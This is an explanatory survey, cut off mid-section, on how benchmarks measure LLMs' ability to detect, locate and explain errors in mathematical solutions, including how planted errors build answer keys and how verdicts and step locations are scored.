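# The gap between detecting and diagnosing errors in LLM mathematical solutions

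## What it means to detect, locate and explain an error

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, solve mathematical problems by writing out their working line by line. People also use them to check finished solutions by students or other models. Detecting an error means saying that the solution is wrong somewhere. Diagnosing it means locating the wrong step and explaining what is wrong with it. Models often detect an error but fail to diagnose it. Since about 2023, researchers have built tests that measure the two abilities separately, at first on school word problems and later on competition problems and proofs.

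A shop problem shows the difference. A customer buys twelve boxes of 8 pens at 3 dollars a pen, and the shop takes 20 percent off the total. What does the customer pay? Suppose a pupil writes:

1. 12 × 8 = 96 pens.
2. 96 × 3 = 278 dollars.
3. 20 percent of 278 is 55.60 dollars.
4. 278 − 55.60 = 222.40 dollars.

The second line is wrong. 96 × 3 is 288, so the discount should be 57.60 dollars and the bill 230.40.

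This is a stepwise solution. Each numbered line is a step, the smallest unit that a judge (the person or model checking the solution) has to mark right or wrong. Where to divide the steps is a matter of convention. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained their model to put each step on its own line. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a second model redraw the boundaries, because some solutions came in fragments and others in long paragraphs. An error can be located only as precisely as the solution is divided. If the pupil had written the whole sum on one line, "step 1" would be the correct location but wouldn't show which part of the sum was wrong.

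### Four tasks on one wrong solution

Detection means deciding whether a solution contains an error. For the pens problem, the right output is "yes", and a judge can reach it without reading step 2. It can multiply 12 × 8 × 3 × 0.8 to get 230.40, compare that with the pupil's 222.40, and reject the solution. If half the solutions in the test were wrong, random guessing would also be right half the time.

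Localization means giving the number of the first wrong step, or a marker such as −1 if there is none. Here the right output is 2, out of five possible answers. Guessing succeeds less often as solutions get longer. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) used two collections of wrong solutions, one averaging about 6 steps and the other about 13. Picking a step at random found the first error 18 percent of the time in the shorter solutions and under 10 percent in the longer ones.

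To explain an error, a judge has to state what is wrong, in this case that 96 × 3 is 288, not 278. A judge can locate the error correctly and still explain it wrongly. It might answer "step 2, because the discount has to come off before you multiply by the price", which names the right step but gives a false reason, since the order of the multiplications makes no difference. *ScalePRM* (2025), a method for training models to check solutions, includes a prompt for reviewing their checks, and one of the mistakes it lists is a correct label with an incorrect or incomplete explanation. Explanations are also harder to grade, because a program cannot compare two pieces of prose the way it compares two step numbers. *MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) grades the stated reason only when the judge has already rejected the solution and named the right step. Asking for a category instead makes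 grading easier. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) has the model pick one of nine error types. "Calculation error" would be correct for the pens problem, but it leaves out what the product should have been.

Correction means producing a repaired solution, here one ending in 230.40. A judge can do this by discarding the pupil's work and solving the problem afresh, so in that respect correction is not the hardest of the four tasks. Li and colleagues count a correction as successful when the final answer is right, so a fresh solution passes. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) found in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* that models which struggled to locate a mistake could often fix it once told where it was. The ability to correct an error is therefore little evidence of the ability to diagnose it, or the reverse, and it is better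 to keep correction separate from diagnosis, which here means localization plus a true explanation.

Detecting an error can mean recognizing that the final answer is wrong or that some step is. Diagnosis depends on the second sense, which covers any error in any step. Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, treat these as separate questions and add localization as a third. In some of their test solutions, a middle step is invalid but they reset the final line to the correct value. In the pens example, step 4 would then read 230.40 despite the 278 above it. A judge who compares only final answers would pass that solution. Such cases also occur naturally. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, found errors in 107 of 237 model-written solutions to hard physics questions, and 24 of those 107 still ended at the right answer.

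The literature has no agreed vocabulary for these tasks, and some of the terms are misleading. "Error identification" usually means localization, as in the ErrorID task in *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025). But "mistake identification" meant detection in a 2025 competition on grading AI tutors' replies, described in *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025). In that competition, "mistake location" covered both pointing to the error and explaining it, which makes it close to diagnosis.

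| Task | Output | Right output for the pens | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Yes or no | Yes, there is an error | "Error presence" in Li and colleagues; "solution correctness" in Zeng and colleagues; "response-level correctness" in Pandit and colleagues |
| Localization | A step number, or "none" | Step 2 | "Error step" in Li and colleagues; "mistake finding" in Tyen and colleagues; "ErrorID" in Pandit and colleagues |
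| Explanation | A statement of the fault | 96 × 3 is 288, not 278 | "Error reason" in Zeng and colleagues; "error type", a coarser version, in Li and colleagues |
| Correction | A repaired solution | 230.40 dollars | "Output correction" in Tyen and colleagues |

### Why the first error

In steps 3 and 4 of the pen solution, the arithmetic is correct: twenty percent of 278 is 55.60, and the subtraction is right too. But both steps use a wrong number, so it is unclear whether a judge should mark them wrong.

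Researchers disagree about whether a step that follows correctly from an earlier mistake is itself an error. Pandit and colleagues mark any step derived from a mistake as incorrect, as a strict competition grader would. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, also label every step after the first failure incorrect. They note that PRMBench, a collection of test solutions, marks only the erroneous steps themselves, so its usual score would penalize a model for following their rule. The same label for a later step can therefore be right in one test and wrong in another. All these schemes agree on where the first error is, which is the main reason most tests ask only for the earliest error. Tyen and colleagues had their annotators stop there to avoid ruling on sound deductions from a false premise.

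An error is obvious in 96 × 3 = 278 but harder to define in more advanced work. Yeadon and colleagues define the first error as the earliest step that commits to a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the solution's own earlier reasoning. Under their rule, trying an approach and dropping it is not an error, but misapplying a law while trying it is. A plausible claim with no proof isn't an error either. Pandit and colleagues are stricter about missing support and give no credit for a step that lacks it. If a proof has a gap in step 3 and a false equation in step 7, its first error is therefore step 7 under Yeadon's rule and step 3 under Pandit's. An older definition, which *AutoPRM* (2024) takes from Uesato and colleagues, also counts a step as an error if it must be revised before the solution can be correct.

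How much people disagree about where an error is depends on the material. Tyen and colleagues hired annotators with no special expertise to check simple tasks such as sorting words and multistep arithmetic. They agreed almost perfectly (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 1 is full agreement, was 0.98 or higher). In the pilot for the physics study, six annotators checked 18 solutions. Pairs of them agreed 86 percent of the time on whether a solution contained an error but only 43 percent of the time on the exact step, or 64 percent if a neighbouring step counted as a match. On easy problems, then, the location of the first error is close to a matter of fact. On very hard ones, people too have more trouble agreeing on where an error is than on whether there is one, so some of what looks like a model's failure to locate an error may reflect disagreement over where it is.

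### Verifiers and process reward models

A verifier is a model prompted or trained to judge solutions. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) describes an influential early version, which reads a problem and a candidate solution and returns the probability that the solution is correct. Cobbe and colleagues labelled the training solutions by final answer alone, so a solution with bad reasoning counted as correct if it happened to reach the right answer. To use the verifier, they had another model write 100 solutions to a problem and kept the one with the highest score. This set-up does not require the verifier to locate the error in a rejected solution.

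A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Lightman and colleagues trained one on about 800,000 human labels for individual steps, and the labels for each solution stopped at its first incorrect step. The score of a whole solution is the product of its step scores, which estimates the probability that every step is correct. Pandit and colleagues use such a model to locate an error by taking the first step that scores below a set threshold.

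Even in the pens example, a model can correctly reject the solution but locate the error in the wrong step. To illustrate with invented scores, suppose the threshold is 0.5. A model that scores the four steps 0.98, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.55 gives the solution about 0.03 overall and points to step 2. A model that scores them 0.97, 0.81, 0.45 and 0.40 gives the solution about 0.14 and also rejects it, but points to step 3, where the arithmetic is fine.

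Process reward models score each step, but Pandit and colleagues object that the score measures only whether a step could lead to a correct final answer, not whether the step is true. The score also doesn't include an explanation of the error, so these models can be tested only on detection and localization. A full diagnosis has to come from a verifier that writes text, usually a general-purpose LLM instructed to criticize the solution (papers call these generative verifiers or critics).

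### Who needs more than a verdict

A verdict is enough for picking the best of 100 candidate solutions, since nobody will read the other 99, but several other uses need the diagnosis.

The difference is clearest in tutoring. Kochmar and colleagues expect a good tutor's reply to point to the mistake and explain it, not just say that there is one. Mazdarani and Toxtli point out that a wrong location can mislead the student, so it can be worse than none. A student told to look again at the discount would recheck a calculation that was right, perhaps decide it was wrong, and leave the 278 uncorrected.

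A proof's author is in a similar position, and also has no final answer to check. Being told only that a forty-step proof is wrong is almost useless. The procedure in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) instead gives each step its own status. A step stays open until the model either works it out in detail and marks it verified, or finds a distinct logical error and marks it flawed. The model then has to confirm each supposed flaw, and the step returns to open if the objection does not hold up.

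In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) observe that research on supervising AI systems on work the supervisor can't fully check has mostly examined whether a judge reaches the right yes-or-no decision, and much less often whether the judge found the real problem. They worry that a judge who rejects flawed solutions for the wrong reasons may be relying on rules of thumb that stop working as the problems get harder, and that a record of correct verdicts would not reveal this.

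Training also requires the correct location of an error. Lightman and colleagues favour step-level feedback partly because it specifies exactly where an error occurs, so that training can act on that step. If the feedback marks step 3 of the pen solution as the error, training penalizes a correct percentage calculation and leaves the false product unpenalized. Similarly, a model that revises its own draft on a verifier's advice may rewrite the wrong part if the location is wrong.

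### The gap, stated precisely

A judge who reads a solution line by line and stops at the first false statement reaches a verdict and locates the error at the same time. Lightman and colleagues point out that when human labellers have no easily checked final answer, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to finding its first mistake. A judge can detect an error without locating it only when the verdict comes from another source, such as solving the problem again or a general tendency to say "wrong".

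The gap is the share of wrong solutions that a judge rejects without naming the real fault. Take *N* wrong solutions. The judge rejects *R* of them, names the correct first error in *L* of those, and gives a true explanation as well in *D* of those. Then

gap = (*R* − *D*) / *N* = (*R* − *L*) / *N* + (*L* − *D*) / *N*.

The first term covers rejections that point to the wrong step or to no step, the second covers right locations with false explanations. If a judge rejects 90 of 100 wrong solutions, locates the error in 60 and explains it correctly in 55, the gap is 35 points, of which 30 come from location and 5 from explanation. Many studies grade no explanations and so measure only the first term. (A close relative is the discriminator-critique gap of Saunders and colleagues, from 2022, which compares how well a model recognizes flawed answers with how well it can put the flaws into words.)

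Yeadon and colleagues further classify the location result for each flawed solution as early, exact, late or missed. In the pens example, naming step 1 is early, step 2 is exact, step 3 or 4 is late, and accepting the solution is a miss. Early and late results make up the first term of the gap. Misses do not count towards the gap, so a judge who accepts everything has a gap of zero despite detecting no errors. The gap is therefore only meaningful alongside the detection rate and the judge's record on correct solutions, since a judge who always answers "wrong" detects every error.

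## How planted errors create an answer key

To score how well a judge locates errors, researchers need to know which step is wrong. They can have people read wrong solutions and mark the first error, but this is slow, and the readers disagree on hard material. Or they can insert a mistake into a correct solution, so that they already know where it is. This is called a planted error, an injected error, or a perturbation. The answer key records the error's location, and often its type and an explanation.

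### From a correct solution to a recorded error

The procedure begins with a seed, a solution that the researchers have good reason to think is correct. For school problems, the seed can come from a published collection with worked answers. For *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) took seeds from PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues' collection of human-written step labels, and kept only solutions that were correct throughout. In formal logic, a theorem prover (a program that builds proofs by applying fixed rules of inference) can supply as many seeds as needed.

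The researchers then choose a step and a type of error, and rewrite the step. A program can do this by rule, such as changing a plus sign to a minus sign. A language model can make less mechanical changes and can work from short instructions. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025), the model receives one line of a real proof and must make it incorrect "but still mathematically sensible" with a single change. Its edits included changing "irrational" to "rational" and x² to x³.

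Next comes a decision about the steps after the error, which matters enough to have its own section below. Automatic filters then remove failed attempts, such as output in the wrong format, and people read a sample of what is left to see how often the rewriter did what it was told. For the pens problem, a finished record might contain:

- Location: step 2.
- Original text: 96 × 3 = 288 dollars.
- New text: 96 × 3 = 278 dollars.
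- Type: calculation error.
- Explanation: the product is 288. Steps 3 and 4 use the false number but are otherwise correct.

Li and colleagues store much the same information for each case, plus the question, the final answer before and after the change, and a flag confirming there is only one error.

### What happens to the later steps

The same false product can produce two quite different test cases.

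| Step | Correct seed | Only step 2 changed | False number carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 × 8 = 96 | 12 × 8 = 96 | 12 × 8 = 96 |
| 2 | 96 × 3 = 288 | 96 × 3 = 278 | 96 × 3 = 278 |
| 3 | 20 percent of 288 is 57.60 | 20 percent of 288 is 57.60 | 20 percent of 278 is 55.60 |
| 4 | 288 − 57.60 = 230.40 | 288 − 57.60 = 230.40 | 278 − 55.60 = 222.40 |

If only step 2 changes, the bill still comes to 230.40, so a judge that solves the problem again and compares answers will accept the solution. To reject it, the judge has to read the steps. It can notice the mismatch without multiplying anything, because step 2 ends with 278 and step 3 starts from 288. But the mismatch doesn't show which step is wrong, and a judge that trusts the 278 will blame step 3. This version mainly tests whether a judge compares each step with the ones before it, and the arithmetic matters only for choosing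 between steps 2 and 3.

If later steps use the false number, as they do in the pupil's original solution, the mismatch disappears and a judge can find the error only by checking 96 × 3. But the judge can now reach the verdict easily by solving the problem again.

The way errors are planted affects the size of the measured gap. If only one step is changed and the final answer stays correct, a judge will rarely reject the solution without noticing something near the error, so the gap should be small. If the error carries through to the final answer, the judge can more easily tell that the solution is wrong, but locating the error is no easier, so the gap should be larger. The same model could show different gaps on the two versions even though its mathematical ability is the same.

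Another option is to reset the final line, as Mazdarani and Toxtli do. This keeps step 3 consistent with step 2 but adds a second error at step 4, where 278 − 55.60 is not 230.40. Li and colleagues also tried stopping the solution at the wrong step, and found that models then detected and corrected errors better. They suggest that the continuation confuses the models. But the models may also have judged these solutions wrong because they were unfinished, which Li and colleagues could have checked by cutting correct solutions off at the same point. Stopping at the error also can't test whether models can locate it, since it is always in the last line.

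A proof ends with the statement to be proved, so a planted error can't lead to a wrong final answer. The steps after the error either rely on a false claim or no longer follow from the earlier steps, and whether they count as wrong depends on the marking rule.

### EIC-Math, an early example

In 2024, Li and colleagues built EIC-Math (short for error identification and correction), one of the first large tests of this kind. Their seeds came from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems with worked solutions, and from MathQA, a harder set of multiple-choice questions. Because MathQA's own solutions were too unreliable, the researchers replaced them with solutions written by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was no longer among the best. They defined nine types of error and wrote a rule for planting each one.

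| Type | What the rewriter changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation error | The result of a sum, but nothing in the sum itself | 96 × 3 = 278 |
| Counting error | The result of a count | Saturday and Sunday counted as one day |
| Context value error | A number copied from the question | 9 pens to a box, not 8 |
| Hallucination | Adds a fact that is not in the question | A delivery charge |
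| Unit conversion error | A conversion factor | 50 minutes to the hour |
| Operator error | One operator, with the new sum worked out correctly | 96 + 3 = 99 |
| Formula confusion error | The formula | Perimeter in place of area |
| Missing step | Deletes a step | No discount |
| Contradictory step | A number copied from an earlier step | 20 percent of 298, after step 2 gave 288 |

GPT-4 rewrote the solutions, using a prompt with five worked examples. It changed a randomly chosen step according to the rule and carried the false result into any later step that used it. The prompt also required the final answer to change. This produced 1,800 cases, 100 for each error type from each collection. Two evaluators checked 180 of them, with a third to settle disagreements. They checked that each case had a single error of the right type and that the recorded step was the first wrong one. Li and colleagues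 report that 92.5 percent of the sample passed, which isn't a whole number of cases, so it may be an average.

They then had models say whether each solution was correct and, if not, name the first wrong step.

| Model | GSM8K, verdict | GSM8K, step | MathQA, verdict | MathQA, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.946 | 0.843 | 0.954 | 0.714 |
| GLM-4 | 0.819 | 0.640 | 0.892 | 0.551 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.598 | 0.147 | 0.642 | 0.173 |
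| Gemini Pro | 0.541 | 0.359 | 0.389 | 0.239 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.914 | 0.184 | 0.861 | 0.176 |

On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 rejected about 60 percent of the solutions but located the error in only 15 percent. GPT-4 did far better on both tasks, and its two rates differed by about 10 points.

These verdict scores have a serious weakness because every solution behind them is wrong. Without control solutions (correct ones mixed in to catch a model that always answers "wrong"), the verdict score is just the rate at which a model rejects solutions. LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, scores nearly as high as GPT-4 at detection on GSM8K, but its rejection rate on those same cases depended heavily on what else the prompt requested. It was 54 percent when the prompt requested only a verdict, 91 percent when it also requested the wrong step, 40 percent with the error type, and 87 percent with a correction.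 The solutions didn't change, so most of that variation has nothing to do with the errors in them. When LLaMA-2-7B rejected a solution, it named the right step about one time in five, the same rate as random guessing on a five-step solution. The 73-point difference between its detection and diagnosis scores is therefore mostly evidence of a tendency to answer "wrong".

Li and colleagues did use controls in a side experiment on prompt wording, with 50 correct and 50 wrong solutions for each error type. They scored it with F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. On an evenly split set like this one, a judge that calls every solution correct gets 0.667. When asked for only a yes or no, LLaMA-2-7B scored exactly 0.667 on both collections. A different prompt, with a warning that there might be errors, pushed it towards rejecting nearly every solution, and its score on MathQA fell to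 0.113.

If 7.5 percent of the cases fail the specification, even a perfect judge might lose several points on locating errors because the key is wrong. That could explain a good part of the 10-point gap between GPT-4's two scores on GSM8K. It could not explain GPT-3.5's 45-point gap, and probably not GPT-4's 24-point gap on MathQA, although the seeds there were less trustworthy.

Averaged over the four prompts, GPT-4 rejected only 68 percent of the solutions with a calculation error, but at least 93 percent of those with each of the other eight error types. A planted calculation error changes the least text, since the formula is right and only the result is wrong. But the final answer was wrong in these solutions too, so GPT-4 cannot have been reliably comparing it with an answer of its own.

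### Newer designs

PRMBench is larger and has longer solutions. Song and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions into 6,216 cases averaging 13.4 steps, and labelled all 83,456 steps. Cases have 2.1 wrong steps on average, and the first comes at about step 8. Most steps in a flawed solution are still correct, so comparing a judge's accuracy on correct and wrong steps can reveal a bias toward accepting or rejecting them. ReasonEval-7B, a process reward model, judged 95.5 percent of correct steps correctly but only 21.2 percent of wrong ones. GPT-4o scored 82.9 and 58.2 percent. On a combined score where random guessing gets 50, the best models reached 68.8 and human volunteers 83.8.

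At least two of PRMBench's nine categories are not errors in the usual sense. One consists of redundant steps, which Song and colleagues say do not affect correctness, yet a judge loses marks for accepting such a step as true. In another, all the solutions are correct, to test whether a judge accepts several routes to the same answer. It is therefore better to look at the categories separately when using PRMBench to measure error detection.

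Olympiad proofs need a different kind of key because graders give them partial credit. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) plant errors to fit a chosen grade. They take a reference solution and its marking scheme, pick a target score from 0 to 7, and damage the parts of the proof that would earn the missing points. They made 48 such solutions by hand from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, then automated the process in a pipeline called TROJAN, which gives a model a target score for each criterion in the marking scheme. The model may closely paraphrase the reference solution where a criterion keeps full marks, and it plants an error of matching severity where a criterion loses points. The same model then criticizes the result under a separate prompt and revises it, until the critic has accepted the proof several times in a row or the loop reaches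 its limit on rounds. The key is the grade with a written justification, so it can test whether a judge correctly assesses how serious an error is, but not directly whether the judge can identify the step where it occurs.

For the audit, two experts graded 50 of the automatically produced proofs, and their grades never differed by more than one point. The planted grade was within one point of the experts' for 83 percent of the proofs and within two points for 90 percent. So for about one proof in six, the planted grade was further from the experts' grades than those grades ever were from each other. On the handmade set, Ospanov and colleagues tested 20 models, and none agreed with the experts as closely as the two experts agreed with each other. They also found that training a model on TROJAN's output brought its grades closer to experts' grades.

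In formal mathematics, a computer can confirm that an edit really broke the proof. Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRewardBench*, work in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid. They built 250 pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect proof of the same olympiad-level statement, using Claude Opus 4.5 to produce the incorrect ones in five ways:

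- It makes one small change to a correct proof, such as swapping one hypothesis for a similar one.
- It adds comments defending the reasoning in a proof that a theorem-proving model had already got wrong.
- It replaces the Lean proof with Python code.
- It writes a proof containing a typical model mistake, such as applying the wrong rule.
- It writes a long, sophisticated-looking proof that fails.

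Only the first of these plants an error in a correct solution. Except for the Python cases, every incorrect proof had to parse as Lean code but fail the checker, and a further filter removed trivial faults. The key records only which proof of the pair is wrong, so the benchmark tests detection but not location.

Ulusan and colleagues tested the models in two ways. When a model compared the two proofs directly, it had to choose the correct one in both orders, so random guessing would score 25 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest at 59.8 percent, and GPT-5.2 scored 39.7. The best model trained specifically to write Lean proofs scored 24.4. When the models rated each proof separately, Claude Opus 4.5 led with 70.1 percent. It had also written the incorrect proofs, and it's hard to say how much that familiarity helped.

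Errors are best planted in solutions that are correct by construction. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) presents ProofGrid, a set of tasks in elementary formal logic. In the main proof-checking task, a judge has to decide whether a proof is correct and, if it isn't, identify the faulty line, name the type of error and describe it. The formal language is small enough that a program can check each line and produce the answer key. However, a theorem prover wrote only 38 of the 300 proofs, and random errors were then planted in some of those. Language models wrote the other 262, and the errors in them are natural.

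Half of the 300 proofs are correct, which makes the scores for yes-or-no verdicts much easier to interpret than EIC-Math's. DeepSeek-V3 rejected 291 of the 300 and scored 46 percent on the verdict. Rejecting proofs at the same rate would have scored about 97 percent on a test with no correct proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97 percent on the verdict and 94 percent on the full task, o3 scored 92 and 82 percent, and GPT-4o scored 51 and 23 percent.

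A harder version has 50 prover-written proofs of 720 to 987 lines, nine of which contain exactly one planted error. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 69 percent for the verdict and 65 percent for the full task, while GPT-5.4 scored 48 and 44 percent. Since 41 of the proofs are correct, a judge who accepted all 50 would have scored 82 percent for the verdict. Arkoudas and Batzoglou conclude from the small gaps between the two scores that the models' main difficulty was deciding whether a proof is correct, not finding the error. That may be right, but the full task adds a requirement only for the nine flawed proofs, so the two scores can differ by at most 18 points. Nine errors are also too few to show much about how well the models locate them.

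| Test | Seed | Who plants the error | Key | Check on the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIC-Math (Li and colleagues) | GSM8K solutions, and GPT-3.5's solutions to MathQA | GPT-4 | Step, type, explanation | People checked 180 cases, and 92.5 percent passed |
| PRMBench (Song and colleagues) | Fully correct PRM800K solutions | GPT-4o | Every wrong step, and its category | People checked 10 percent of cases, and over 92 percent passed |
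| TROJAN (Ospanov and colleagues) | Olympiad reference solutions | A model that critiques its own work | Grade and justification | Experts graded 50 proofs, and 83 percent were within one point |
| FormalRewardBench, small edits (Ulusan and colleagues) | Proofs that passed Lean's checker | Claude Opus 4.5 | Which proof is wrong | Lean rejects every edited proof |
| ProofGrid, long proofs (Arkoudas and Batzoglou) | Proofs by a theorem prover | Random corruption | Line, type, description | A program verified the original proofs |

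### How the key can be false or too easy

Sometimes the edit doesn't make the step wrong. The rewriter in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* sees only one line of the proof. One of its sample edits changes "closed interval" to "open interval", which breaks some arguments but not others, and the model can't tell which from that line alone. A judge who correctly accepts a harmless edit is marked wrong. In PRMBench's human check, up to 2 percent of the rewritten solutions did not really differ from the originals, and up to 8 percent had a change that was incorrect or unreasonable. For formal proofs, requiring Lean's checker to reject the edited version rules out this problem.

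The seed solution may already contain an error. If GPT-3.5 made a slip in step 1 of a MathQA solution and GPT-4 then planted an error in step 3, the answer key will list step 3, and a judge that correctly answers 1 will be marked wrong. Formal problems can also be flawed, because Lean checks a proof against the statement as typed, which may not be what its writer meant. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) tested two theorem-proving models on 20 misstated problems from four collections. All 20 were unprovable as written, and the models solved none. After the statements were corrected, one model solved three and the other solved two. Other misstatements make a problem easier than intended, so the two kinds can partly cancel out in an average and go unnoticed. Automatic screening would miss many of them. When the study had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 look for six kinds of mismatch between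 the formal and informal problems, neither model's F1 score exceeded 0.57 on any kind.

A rewriter can also introduce a second mistake by accident, as happens even in the examples that Li and colleagues wrote by hand for GPT-4 to imitate. In one, a man's journeys to a shop should total 168 minutes, and the planted error is an invented traffic delay of 20 minutes. The altered line gives the total as 168 minutes but the sum as 188, a contradiction that a judge could catch without looking at the question. In another example, the original line remains above the altered one, so the same trip takes 0.4 hours in step 3 and 0.2 hours in step 4. The explanation places the error in step 3, one line too early.

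Accidental extra errors matter because a judge needs to notice only one error to reject a solution. Li and colleagues tested this by planting two errors at once, using about 50 solutions for each combination. GPT-4 rejected 61 percent of solutions with only a calculation error, 98 percent of those with only a number miscopied from the question, and 98 percent or more of those with both. An accidental second error can therefore make a difficult case easy to detect, and if it comes before the planted one, the recorded location is also wrong.

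Deleting a step can make it unclear which step the key should mark as the first wrong one. If the rewriter removes the last line of the pens solution, the pupil stops at a discount of 57.60 dollars and gives that as the bill. Every remaining line is true, so the choice of step is a matter of convention. A judge that says the solution is unfinished has diagnosed the error correctly, whichever step number it gives.

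An altered line can also stand out by its wording or notation. For example, changing "=" to "≠" in the middle of a derivation produces a line that hardly anyone would write. A judge may find the line because it looks odd, without following the argument. TROJAN's paraphrasing probably helps, because the model rewrites the sound parts of the proof as well as the damaged ones.

Finally, some planted errors are mistakes nobody would make. In EIC-Math's examples, a solver who correctly converts 0.4 hours to 24 minutes also treats two hours as 100 minutes, and another averages three journeys by adding 3 to the total. To try to avoid this, Ulusan and colleagues had Claude sort the mistakes in proofs that theorem-proving models had got wrong, and based one of their five methods on the common patterns.

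### Planted or natural errors

Pandit and colleagues object to planted errors altogether, and name PRMBench as an example. They argue that text by people and text by models can differ a great deal in style and substance, so a solution edited from a human original may not resemble the solutions a verifier will check in practice. They also argue that planted errors may not be the ones models make. For Hard2Verify, they therefore used unedited solutions from leading models and had experts mark every step.

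The main argument for planting errors is that it takes less human work. Hard2Verify took more than 500 hours of human work for 200 solutions, or over two and a half hours each. Ospanov and colleagues make the same point about expert grading in general, and add that researchers who collect natural errors have little control over which ones turn up. Researchers who plant errors can choose the type and number, such as exactly 100 unit conversion errors. Li and colleagues also planted calculation errors at each step of eight-step problems, with 50 cases per step, and found that the error's position made little difference to detection.

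Planting an error also makes its location more certain, at least when the seed solution is correct. It avoids most of the disagreement that Yeadon and colleagues' annotators had over the exact step. With natural errors, the experts may also have missed some. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), the key lists real errors that expert referees found in proofs, each with an excerpt and a description, and the grader is prompted to treat the list as correct and complete. A verifier therefore gets no credit for finding a real error that the referees overlooked. When an error is planted in a verified proof, the list is complete.

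There is less evidence on whether the two kinds of error give different results. Song and colleagues compared seven process reward models' scores on PRMBench with their success at picking the best of eight unedited solutions by another model. The two rankings were essentially unrelated (an average rank correlation of −0.05, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Math-Shepherd-7B had the lowest PRMBench score but was among the best at picking solutions. These results don't prove that planted errors are unrepresentative, because the picking task rewards a correct final answer rather than correct steps. The seven models also scored within about two and a half points of each other on that task, so their order may be mostly noise.

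Detection rates do seem to depend on which model plants the errors. Li and colleagues repeated part of EIC-Math with GLM-4 as the rewriter instead of GPT-4. GPT-4 detected 68 percent of the calculation errors it had planted and 82 percent of those GLM-4 had planted. GLM-4 detected 47 percent of GPT-4's and 61 percent of its own. GPT-4 was the best judge with either rewriter, and detection rates for unit conversion errors barely changed. Because changing the rewriter can move a detection rate by 14 points, the rate for planted errors is a poor guide to the rate for natural ones, although the ranking of the judges may be more reliable.

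A direct test would give the same judges planted and natural errors in solutions to the same problems, matched for length and type of mistake. ProofGrid is suited to such a test because it contains both kinds of error in one formal language and uses one program to locate them. But its main checking task has only 38 prover-written proofs, so it has too few planted errors for a precise comparison.

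## How verdicts, locations and explanations are scored

The formula used to score a judge's replies against an answer key can determine which judge looks better. Suppose a test has *N* wrong solutions and *M* correct ones. As in the definition of the gap, a judge rejects *R* of the wrong solutions, correctly locates the first error in *L* of them, and also explains that error correctly in *D*. It accepts *A* of the correct solutions. The running example below uses *N* = *M* = 100, *R* = 90, *L* = 60, *D* = 55 and *A* = 80.

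### Formulas for verdicts and steps

Verdict accuracy is the share of all solutions that get the right yes-or-no answer:

verdict accuracy = (*R* + *A*) / (*N* + *M*) = 170 / 200 = 85 percent.

Exact-step accuracy is the share of wrong solutions in which the judge names the first error:

exact-step accuracy = *L* / *N* = 60 / 100 = 60 percent.

Some papers instead calculate it over all solutions, counting "no error" as the right answer for a correct solution. That gives (*L* + *A*) / (*N* + *M*), or 70 percent for the same judge.

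Exact-step accuracy on wrong solutions has the weakness that EIC-Math's verdict scores had, since a judge loses nothing by rejecting correct work. Zheng and colleagues therefore combine it with the accuracy on correct solutions, using the harmonic mean:

balanced F1 = 2 × (*L*/*N*) × (*A*/*M*) / (*L*/*N* + *A*/*M*) = 0.69.

The balanced F1 is a harmonic mean, so it stays nearer the lower of its two inputs. *GPRM* (2026) reports that the process reward model Math-Shepherd located 32.4 percent of errors and accepted 91.7 percent of correct solutions. The plain average of these is 62, but the balanced F1 is 47.9. A judge that accepts every solution or rejects every solution scores zero.

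Recchia and colleagues score verdicts with the ordinary F1, which is a different quantity with the same name. It combines precision (here, the share of accepted solutions that are correct) and recall (the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts). The judge in the running example gets 0.84 on this measure, and a judge that accepts everything gets 0.67, so the two kinds of F1 are not comparable.

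Process reward models score each step, so somebody has to choose the cut-off below which a step counts as wrong. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) follows the usual ProcessBench procedure of picking the cut-off that gives the highest balanced F1 on the school word problems. The result for those problems is therefore a best case, because the same solutions are used to choose the cut-off and to test the model.

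Exact matching is also strict. *OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) scored the same replies under three rules. The open model gpt-oss-120b got 84.7 percent of ProcessBench right when it had to name the exact step, 90.4 percent when a neighbouring step also counted, and 96.2 percent on the verdict alone. Answers that were one step off account for about half of the 11.5-point difference between the verdict and exact-step scores. Correct solutions make up a third of the test and score the same under all three rules, so the difference on wrong solutions alone is nearly 18 points. But accepting neighbouring steps makes guessing easier. On ten-step solutions with errors spread evenly, a random guess falls within one step of the error 28 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for an exact hit.

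When training their own verifier, Wu and colleagues use a graded score instead. A wrong verdict loses one point, and a right verdict earns λ^*d*, where *d* is the number of steps between the judge's answer and the key, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

### The MR-Score

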